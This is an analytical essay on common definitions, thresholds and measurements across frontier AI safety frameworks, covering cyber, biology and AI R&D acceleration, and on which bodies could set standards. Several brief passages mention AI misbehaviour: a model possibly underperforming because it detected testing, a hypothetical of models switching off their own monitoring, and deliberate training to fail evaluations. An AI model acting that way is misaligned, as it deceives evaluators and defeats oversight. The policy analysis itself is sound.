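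Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly the same danger. But High depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on how much harm would follow, so a capability can meet the first without reaching the second. For example, OpenAI would rate a model High if it automates break-ins at reasonably well-defended companies. If criminal groups already have more break-ins than they can turn into money, though, extra ones add little harm, and Google DeepMind's level might not apply. Google DeepMind kept this wording in its April 2026 edition and still gives no number for "severe".

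Unlike the other three companies, Amazon specifies how skilled the attacker is. It sets its threshold for a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and compares the model with other publicly available tools.

### Expected harm

To put both kinds of threshold into one unit, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, the average amount of harm per year:

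expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate it for each type of attack with and without the model, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences. With invented round numbers, the sum looks like this:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |
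| With the model | 1,500 | 2% | $1 million | $30 million |

The model adds $20 million a year. A quarter of that comes from the extra attempts alone, half from the higher success rate alone, and the last quarter from the two together.

The result then has to reflect who can use the model, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure figure. The figure is 1 when anybody can use the model through the company's servers, below 1 when only vetted customers can, and above 1 for open weights, because people who download a model can strip out its safeguards. If vetting lowers the figure to 0.1, the invented model adds $2 million in harm instead of $20 million. The same model can therefore exceed a harm limit under one form of release but not another, which a threshold based only on capability would not show.

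### How far exposure has to fall

Anterola and colleagues apply the method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, using $1 billion a year as their reference line. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, and divide it among ten types of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage. They then estimate how many attempts the model would add and how often those would succeed.

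| Form of release | Added harm per year | Share of public access |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | 200% |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | 100% |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 58% |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | 0.5% |
| Inside the company only | under $0.01 billion | close to 0 |

Keeping the harm under $1 billion requires cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.0147). Safeguards that stopped 90% of the harm would still leave $6.8 billion.

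Very little of this is based on measurement. The $500 billion comes from outside research, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the model's success rate in two of the ten attack types comes from its results on the 32-step network range. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the rest themselves: the split among the ten types, which they set to total $500 billion, the number of extra attempts, the other success rates and all the exposure figures. The conclusion about vetted customers is especially fragile, because that row would also pass $1 billion if the exposure figures for vetted access were a little over three times as high.

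The conclusion about public access is more robust. At the bottom of the interval, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The calculation also ignores how AI helps defenders, but if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, $18.25 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues treat six completions in ten on the range as a 60% success rate against real companies, although their own step-by-step estimate for such an attack is 8.4%. Using the lower rate, the bottom of the interval and full defence against common attacks together would reduce the total to about $0.55 billion, while any one of these changes alone would leave it far above the threshold. Halving all the guesses about extra attempts would halve the total.

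The published calculation also leaves out part of the formula by counting only the added attempts. In the invented example, this would give $10 million (500 attempts at 2%) instead of $20 million. Counting this way assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If they matched the newcomers' success rates in the six most common types of attack, the total would be about $164 billion, and exposure would have to fall to 0.6%.

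### A yearly total against a single-incident law

Anterola and colleagues compare an annual total of $67.9 billion with SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. They acknowledge the mismatch and describe the threshold as an order-of-magnitude reference. About 73% of that total comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware attacks on small firms. They estimate that one successful phishing attack causes $10,000 of harm, so 100,000 such attacks would reach $1 billion even though none would meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

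The mismatch also means that a model can fall below the threshold while risking a catastrophe. For example, a model that creates a one-in-ten chance each year of a $5 billion attack adds $0.5 billion of expected annual harm, although the attack itself would cause five times the legal figure in damage. A company that used this method would need a separate limit for single disasters.

### The proposed cyber trigger

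Anterola and colleagues propose that a model needs stronger safeguards once its completion rate on the 32-step range is distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed software set-up and a number of runs chosen in advance. This trigger does not use the dollar figures. They argue that the first full completions, in 2026, marked a real change in what models can do, and that this would justify the trigger even if the harm estimates turned out wrong.

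The proposal's threshold is inconsistent with its harm estimates, though, because those estimates, if correct, would justify safeguards long before a model first completes the range. By the same calculation, a model that never completes it adds about $49.9 billion in harm a year under public access, because the range doesn't measure phishing or email fraud. At GPT-5.5's level of two completions in ten attempts, the figure is $55.9 billion.

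The statistical rule requires the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero. This is meant to prevent one noisy run from deciding the matter, but a single success satisfies the rule, however many attempts are made. A model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed, so any success puts the lower end above zero. It is 0.25% for one success in ten attempts and 0.0025% for one in a thousand.

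Because a single success crosses the threshold, a company that runs more tests is more likely to cross it. A model that completes the range 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of completing it at least once in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. Choosing the number of runs in advance makes companies' results comparable only if they all choose the same number.

Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 5% would guard against lucky completions. A model would then need at least three completions in ten runs, or eleven in a hundred, to meet the threshold. The table gives the chance that each rule would flag a model.

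| True completion rate | Above zero, 10 runs | Above 5%, 10 runs | Above 5%, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 99% |

With only ten runs, the stricter rule would miss two-thirds of the models that succeed a fifth of the time, so it makes sense only with many more runs. Anterola and colleagues considered a 5% level for the completion rate itself but rejected such levels because any particular value is hard to defend. There is also a reasonable case for acting on one success, since an attacker can keep trying until one run works. A framework based on this view could set the threshold at "one completion in ten runs" and drop the interval.

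The trigger would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the range, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy required a response. The common rule would have required stronger safeguards for both models, whatever else their developers chose to do.

By December, the leading models were well past this point. Anterola and colleagues expected this and sketched two higher steps, one for finding unknown flaws and one for breaking into hardened targets without help. They suggest testing the first with CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. The best models solved about 20% of the full set, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset with its own set-up, so the minimum would have to specify which version of the test to use. Anterola and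 colleagues give no passing score for either step. They also found no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic for OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI has since applied to Astra. The proposal therefore has the least detail for the most capable models, where a common rule is now most needed.

An outside tester with access to the model could check the range result today. To check the exposure figures, the tester would also need to know how often false identities get through vetting, how often users get around refusals, and how well the company protects its weights. A company that missed the common minimum would also face no penalty under SB 53, because the law enforces only the company's own framework.

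### Why biology yields no number

In biology, the three companies' lower thresholds already describe much the same kind of help, so wording is not the main obstacle. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, but they can't fill in any of its three terms. Cyber analysts have records of breaches and complaints, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Specialists can estimate all three terms, but they have no records to check their estimates against.

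The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the other five stages together succeed once in a thousand attempts. The attack then works 0.05% of the time. A model that makes planning certain to succeed raises this to 0.1%, so success is still very unlikely but twice as likely as before.

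Some stages also have more than one route. An attacker might order synthetic DNA or obtain a sample from a culture collection. If the routes are independent and each works 10% of the time, an attacker who tries both succeeds 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Counting only one route would understate the danger.

Existing tests cover these stages unevenly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures laboratory troubleshooting, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%. Formulation and delivery have no agreed test. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. Participants' plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the ratio of 2 that the company uses as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence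 intervals, so the rise and the dip could both be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the trials to check either explanation.

Anterola and colleagues therefore only specify what a biological minimum would look like. Experts would estimate the model's effect on each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulations. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of the results was above, for example, a doubling of the chance of success, so a one-in-ten chance that the model more than doubles it would be enough.

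They add a condition that the gain must come mainly from acquisition, formulation or delivery, where attackers need materials and hands-on skill. They reason that models are already so good at planning that further gains there would not change the chance of success. That holds when the comparison is with earlier models, so the condition implicitly uses a baseline that moves as models improve. But their stated baseline is the world before generative AI, and against that baseline better planning alone can double the chance of success, as in the example.

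The stages that now hold attackers back may not do so for long. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that current models can guide users through recovering live poliovirus from commercially bought synthetic DNA. Their scenarios also involve far more deaths than California's legal cutoff of 50, so a minimum threshold that applies only to pandemic-scale danger would miss attacks that the state already counts as catastrophic.

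### The pace of AI research

Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so its threshold can't be set by counting attempts or casualties. But all three companies refer to the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's threshold involves a doubling of the pace. OpenAI's refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

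Anterola and colleagues reconcile Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording by comparing how much extra progress each requires. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace for a year, which yields 24 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. OpenAI's is five times the normal pace for "several" months. If "several" means three, that yields 15 months' worth, also 12 more than usual. The researchers therefore propose a common minimum of five times the normal pace for at least three months. If "several" means six, however, OpenAI's wording requires 24 extra months of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's.

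To measure the pace, they suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so that it stays useful when models master some of them. The test compares a company's new model with its best model from at least three months earlier. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, the calculation for Claude Mythos Preview runs as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year.
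- Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138, 357 days later. That gives a trend of 16.4 points a year.
- 43.6 divided by 16.4 is 2.66, so Mythos Preview is below the limit of 5. It would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it.

The trend has to come from a fixed period, because steady acceleration would raise a moving one and no model might ever break it.

Mythos Preview is also a good test of whether the common minimum matches the companies' thresholds. Its pace was more than double the trend, which added about seven extra months of progress over the 134 days. Anthropic's doubling threshold requires 12 extra months of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. If Mythos Preview's pace continued, it would reach 12 extra months in a little over seven months, but it would never meet the common minimum, however long it lasted. Even four times the trend for a whole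 year, which adds 36 extra months, would not meet that minimum. Google DeepMind's earlier example of substantial acceleration, twice the 2020–2024 pace, would not meet it either.

A minimum can reasonably be looser than the strictest company's rule. But the two thresholds set the same amount of extra progress, while the proposed limit applies to the pace. A limit of 12 extra months of progress within any 12-month period would follow the reasoning more closely and catch both a short burst and a long, slower acceleration.

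The index cannot show why progress sped up, so a company that bought far more chips might cross the limit without automating anything. Anterola and colleagues answer that faster progress raises other risks whatever its cause. That is a fair reason for extra caution, but it means the threshold covers more than automated research. The index also shows any speedup late. Mythos Preview's score reflects work done before the model existed, so any help it gives researchers will appear only in its successors' scores. And a company could stay below the limit by delaying a release, unless auditors could test models before they are released.

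The figures for Mythos Preview are rough because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart and took the trend from two models. Anthropic also chose its own benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public index. Even so, readers learn more from a ratio of 2.66 than from a verdict in words. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it noted that AI was automating some parts of the work. Readers would need a figure from the same index to compare that finding with Anthropic's pace, even if the companies never agreed on where to set the limit.

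## Who would write the common terms

Anterola and colleagues can propose a common minimum, but they can't make any company adopt it. The companies already have one joint body that writes definitions, the Frontier Model Forum. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Outside the industry, formal standards organisations publish glossaries of AI terms, and government institutes test the models.

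| Body | Members | Output | Power over companies | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | large AI developers | definitions, taxonomies and advice | none | a new brief about every two months in the first half of 2025 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with others undecided | standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | not announced | launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
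| ISO/IEC and the European committees | national standards organisations | glossaries and formal standards | none, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | usually several years |
| Government testing institutes | government staff | test methods and results | little, unless a law requires the tests | results a week after release, in the case of Kimi K3 |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, which draws heavily on the expertise of its members' staff. According to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the Forum hopes to create standardised evaluation protocols, reporting requirements and metrics for capabilities. Between October 2023 and June 2025 it published seven briefs in this area, starting with one on what "red-teaming" means. Most define terms or compare practices, so the Forum has done more work on definitions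 than on measurements.

Members don't have to use the Forum's terms. Google kept "Critical Capability Level" in its April 2026 framework, ten months after the Forum had used "enabling capability threshold" as a general name for the same thing. Readers can translate between the two labels, but the Forum also can't settle disagreements of substance, such as how much uplift is "significant".

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The rating covers how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the system that security analysts use to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

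Suppose one company fixes a jailbreak that takes an expert a week and unlocks answers about a single software flaw, while another fixes a one-sentence jailbreak that anyone can paste in to unlock everything. Today, both companies could truthfully write that they "found and fixed a jailbreak". A common rating would let readers see the difference, provided that raters at both companies would grade the same jailbreak the same way.

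### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerage firms, and preferred it to a new federal agency. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead "without government oversight".

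*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives the fullest account of the plan. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The last task matters most for a common vocabulary, because the Authority would have to decide what a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" requires.

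The working group had not decided whether the Authority would also run tests. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, already runs some, but part of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. If the Authority only writes standards, companies will share definitions and perhaps test procedures. Their results could also be comparable if the Authority runs the tests itself.

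The Authority would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, though 李 adds that the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The definition of "frontier model" would then determine who pays for tests and who can release a model without them.

FINRA is an imperfect precedent for a body without government oversight. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies had not set out any enforcement powers. A company that disliked the Authority's definition of a threshold could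 probably leave, while a broker that left FINRA would usually have to give up its business with the public.

### Formal standards and their glossaries

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published their main AI glossary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, and the European standards committees adopted it the following year. It defines general terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning". But it came out more than a year before the first safety framework and has no entries for "uplift" or "capability threshold", so two companies could follow it fully and still disagree about much of what is in their frameworks.

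NIST, the American standards agency, collected hundreds of terms in its glossary of trustworthy AI, often listing several definitions of the same term, each from a different document. The glossary helps readers who want to know what a word might mean, but it is less useful for holding a company to one meaning, because the company could choose whichever definition suits it.

Formal standards can also specify procedures precisely without limiting how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its governance framework. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it audits itself. It doesn't set a limit on risk, so the invented company could meet it whether its threshold was a doubling of the graduates' success rate or a tenfold increase.

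The European committees, CEN and CENELEC, could eventually have more influence than their glossary suggests. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models can rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised European standard covers the same duties. If the committees write that standard, their definitions could replace the Code's, and a company that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the Act. But the committees have concentrated instead on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and they missed the original April 2025 deadline for those standards.

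Some newer groups are trying to turn formal standards into something assessors can use. OpenAI helped found one, the Appia Foundation, in 2026. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation's planned output as practical assessment criteria and "a shared technical language" for institutions in different countries. OpenAI also wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and how they checked the results. This list overlaps heavily with the eight details readers need to compare tests.

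The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has common reporting formats. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets each country adapt its response to its own laws. A separate OECD questionnaire covers developers' safety practices. One question in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. OpenAI answered "yes", but a rival that reads one such report a year could give the same answer, so a shared question doesn't guarantee comparable answers.

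### Government testing institutes

Government institutes are the strongest candidates for shared measurements, because they can test several companies' models under the same conditions, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. They can also consult people with security clearances. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that national security testing depends on expertise that only these institutes and their partner agencies have.

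Secrecy limits how far this expertise can help readers of frameworks. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but did not release it publicly. Some of its contents may be too sensitive to publish, but outsiders can't compare a company's thresholds with unpublished definitions.

The institutes also have limited staff. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require a CAISI evaluation before release. In its *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time. The Institute counts about five frontier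 labs. If each released four models a year, CAISI would have to finish an evaluation roughly every two and a half weeks.

### What the recent proposals would share

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting. OpenAI wants the United States to lead the work through CAISI and national industry bodies, together with AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. The standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

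Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that the standards could cover:

- progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take on more of the work of developing their successors, and the amount of autonomous research inside a company;
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person;
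- incidents, with common severity levels and common ways to classify, track and report them.

In *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, Curi (2026) reports that an OpenAI official said the company wants the incident standards to cover both pre-release tests and real-world events. The severity levels could soon be useful to the American and Chinese governments. The weekend before OpenAI published the proposal, their officials discussed notifying each other when an AI incident reached the level of a national security risk. Without a shared scale, one government might report the breach of Hugging Face's systems while the other treated a similar event as a routine security failure.

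On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed shared limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

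OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure of progress, to use alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A score of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

Two companies' perplexity scores are comparable only if both companies use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the second divides it into 25% more tokens. The same total uncertainty is then spread over more tokens, so if the first model scores 8, the second scores 8^(1/1.25), or about 5.3, and looks better. Scoring both models per character would solve this. Perplexity would still not measure how well people can monitor a model, so the first safety check would need a separate test.

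*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have the federal government write the common terms. It says AI has "no common measuring stick", whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with set safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would specify the safeguards for each level, test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside AI companies would then check the safeguards.

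The proposed scale draws on laboratory biosafety levels, as do Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. A laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling and can look up the right precautions, but a company learns what a new model can do only by testing it. Two companies with different tests could assign the same model to different levels, so the agencies would need to agree on measurements as well as definitions. They would also have to avoid the rigidity that led Anthropic to give up detailed lists of controls for future models.

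Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) deals more directly with measurement. Microsoft wants governments to require testing before release for the most advanced models. Countries would adopt compatible specifications for evaluations, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and would run joint tests. One country could then accept another's assessment where the requirements and methods were equivalent. For example, a result on the 32-step network range with 10 million tokens should not count as equivalent to one with 100 million.

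| Proposal | Shared definitions | Shared measurements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | severity levels for incidents; triggers for human review | progress towards self-improvement; amount of autonomous research |
| OpenAI, November | successive limits on capability, with the exact threshold left open | perplexity, alongside other tests |
| Hazard scale, November | hazard levels and the safeguards for each | comparison of the levels with real incidents |
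| Microsoft, December | compatible categories for incidents, with common information fields | compatible test specifications and joint tests |

All four proposals would create a shared vocabulary. The hazard scale has the most ambitious definitions, because it attaches required safeguards to each level. Microsoft's plan would probably do the most to make test results comparable, but it depends on several governments agreeing on specifications that nobody has yet written.

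### Who may assess the companies

A common definition is of limited use if each company can choose its own auditor. The planned Authority would set qualifications for auditors, and Microsoft wants countries to align their qualifications. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, which would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September, when they were on their way to the governor, as its policy chief explained in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

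OpenAI has also started writing its own rules for assessors. In November it began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. A company that writes these rules itself can change them when an assessment goes badly, which is a good reason for someone else to set the minimum requirements.

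Few people have the skills for this work, so the same people appear in several roles. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was on the working group's list of possible scientific advisers to the Authority, although the group had not formally approached everyone on the list. METR would be an obvious source of advice on what auditors need to know, but it could also seek the Authority's certification. The Authority would need a rule that keeps advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

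The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a new private profession is necessary. It argues that because there are only about five frontier labs to examine, the government could assess them faster and more independently. Government assessors would not depend on companies for their income, but the work would add to the workload of institutes that may already be short of staff.

### The dispute over self-regulation

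Supporters of an industry body point to money and expertise. Hassabis argued that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract the best technical staff and pay for computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies can also act before Congress does. They first had in mind a public-private body under a White House executive order, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

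Critics doubt that companies should write rules for themselves. Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient, and Cohere's head, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with these labs and has one of the thinnest frameworks in METR's comparison, so it has its own interest in the outcome. But Gomez's question about who gets to take part is fair, and the earlier virologist example shows why it matters. Only Microsoft's wording clearly covers the model in that example, and Microsoft is not one of the three companies planning the Authority, so a definition drawn only from those three companies' frameworks could easily leave the case out.

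Developers of open models worry more specifically about standards based on safeguards they can't use. Many common safeguards, such as monitoring conversations or blocking users, work only if the developer runs the model on its own servers. If a standard defines adequate protection by these measures, a company that lets people download its weights can't comply, even if its model adds no risk. OpenAI responds that safety requirements should apply only to the few well-resourced labs at the frontier, and Lehane warns against "open-weights policy by another name". That would exempt most open developers for now, but any developer whose model later reached the frontier would have to meet terms it had no part in writing.

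OpenAI's Lehane wrote that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules and democratic oversight, not replace them, and that companies could start on the standards with or without government support. In October OpenAI again called for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was less hopeful, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public worry.

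The Authority's standards could gain some legal force even if the Authority had no powers of its own. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. If the three companies copied the Authority's definitions into their frameworks as firm commitments, California could enforce those commitments until the companies revised the text. Companies outside the Authority would not have to adopt the definitions.

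The companies' expertise is most valuable for designing tests, but they have the most serious conflict of interest over which models need testing and how much risk is acceptable. Although Microsoft helped found the Forum, it favors roughly this division of work, with governments building on the industry's existing practices but keeping authority over requirements, oversight and the most important decisions.

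## How much of the language to standardise

Whoever writes the common terms must also decide whether to standardise only words, or definitions and measurements too. Sharing a word commits a company to almost nothing. Sharing a definition commits it to the same promise as its rivals, and sharing a measurement may oblige it to run the same laboratory trial. An argument for standardising can therefore be convincing for words but weak for measurements, or the reverse.

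### The case for common terms

Common terms would help outsiders compare and audit companies. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, argues that frameworks differ too much for anyone to check one against another. He wants standards bodies to draw up a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model can't secretly tamper with its successor's training unless it can edit the training code and hide the change from reviewers. Testers could check for each ability separately, and every framework could refer to the same list. Pistillo also cites a useful standard from British government guidance, that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met a threshold.

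Careful readers can already translate between the labels that different frameworks use, but translating won't give them a baseline that a company left out, or the amount of expected harm Google DeepMind would accept. The need to compare frameworks is therefore a much stronger argument for standardising definitions and measurements than for standardising labels.

A shared minimum might also ease the pressure to weaken safeguards. Anterola and colleagues point out that the companies describe this pressure themselves. Anthropic, for example, calls safety "a collective action problem". Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, hope for a "race to the top", in which companies improve their frameworks to earn good public grades.

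A shared minimum may change very little if it carries no penalties. Four of the companies that made a joint promise in Seoul later weakened or voided their pledges to pause, so a shared minimum probably needs an enforcer too.

Regulators also need common terms. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, without such terms regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain about who is liable. Other industries already have such rules. Feakins and colleagues cite ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, and the 1992 British regulations that require safety cases for offshore installations.

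California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A company could easily dispute such an order unless the law defined an emergency in terms that apply to every company's models.

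A state can regulate without common definitions, as SB 53 does by holding each company to its own published framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers settle on firmer rules. That is a good reason to start with SB 53, but the law also gives an advantage to companies that promise little, which is a reason to go further later.

Common terms would also let researchers pool incident reports, which OpenAI, Microsoft and the OECD all want in some form. Suppose that at each of ten companies, one model a year switches off its own monitoring. Each company may attribute its case to bad luck, but the ten reports together would look like a pattern. If three companies report a "security breach", four "unexpected behaviour" and three a "software fault", a researcher who searches for only one of these phrases will miss at least six cases.

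When companies pool their incident reports, a company that monitors everything will report more incidents than one that monitors nothing, and will look worse for it. This is a strong objection to ranking companies by their number of incidents, but a much weaker one to pooling the reports to find out why models misbehave.

Finally, small developers could save work by adopting ready-made terms, as METR's template framework already lets them do. *SMRS* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard for surrogate models (fast approximations of slow simulations), adds that researchers can reduce the burden by adopting a standard piece by piece. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) similarly argues that the United States should have a single federal statute because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Standard definitions do seem to save work, but standard measurements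 could add costs, because a start-up with ten employees may be unable to afford a laboratory trial with forty graduates.

### The case against

A standard definition can stay in use after the science behind it has changed. Pistillo acknowledges that an ISO standard usually takes about three years, and models' cyber capabilities can change a lot in that time. The version of GPT-4o released in August 2024 averaged fewer than two of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack. A committee that started work that month on a standard based on this test would have published it in about August 2027. But models had completed the whole attack by April 2026, and by December two models had solved a harder one.

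Pistillo suggests starting with whatever experts already agree on, in a body that can move quickly, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leaving the formal organisations to refine it. SERT, a tool for rating the energy efficiency of servers, is a precedent. An industry consortium developed it, and an ISO/IEC standard later incorporated it. This approach should work well for names and reporting formats, since "token budget" will probably mean the same thing in 2029. It works less well for a threshold tied to a particular test. Such a threshold should have an expiry date, so that whoever set it has to renew or replace it.

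Companies may also follow the letter of a threshold instead of its purpose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If one completed attack in ten runs triggers stronger safeguards, a company could choose the weakest software set-up the rules allow, or train its model to do badly on that exercise.

Vague wording does not protect against this, though. A company whose threshold is "significant" help does not need to manipulate a test, because it can decide that the help was not significant. With a precise threshold, a cheating company has to do something that an auditor could discover. The objection is therefore a good reason to vary the tests and keep some tasks private, but not to prefer loose definitions.

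A third worry is that a shared label can create false confidence by hiding differences in practice, as RAND's security levels can. Companies could publish the reasoning behind each label, which would help an auditor but do little for someone who sees "High" in two headlines and assumes that the two models are equally dangerous. The objection therefore holds if companies share only the words.

Some of the variety between frameworks is also worth keeping. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' approaches vary to suit the settings in which they develop and release models. These differences have already been useful, because if every company had copied Anthropic's first policy in 2023, they would all have inherited its placeholder tests.

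*SMRS* answers a similar objection in its own field by saying that a standard can specify how researchers evaluate and report their work without specifying which methods they use. This is partly convincing, because companies learn little from each other's experiments if they all measure the results differently. But a standard allows variety only in what it leaves open. It should leave open the choice of safeguards, because nobody yet knows which ones work best.

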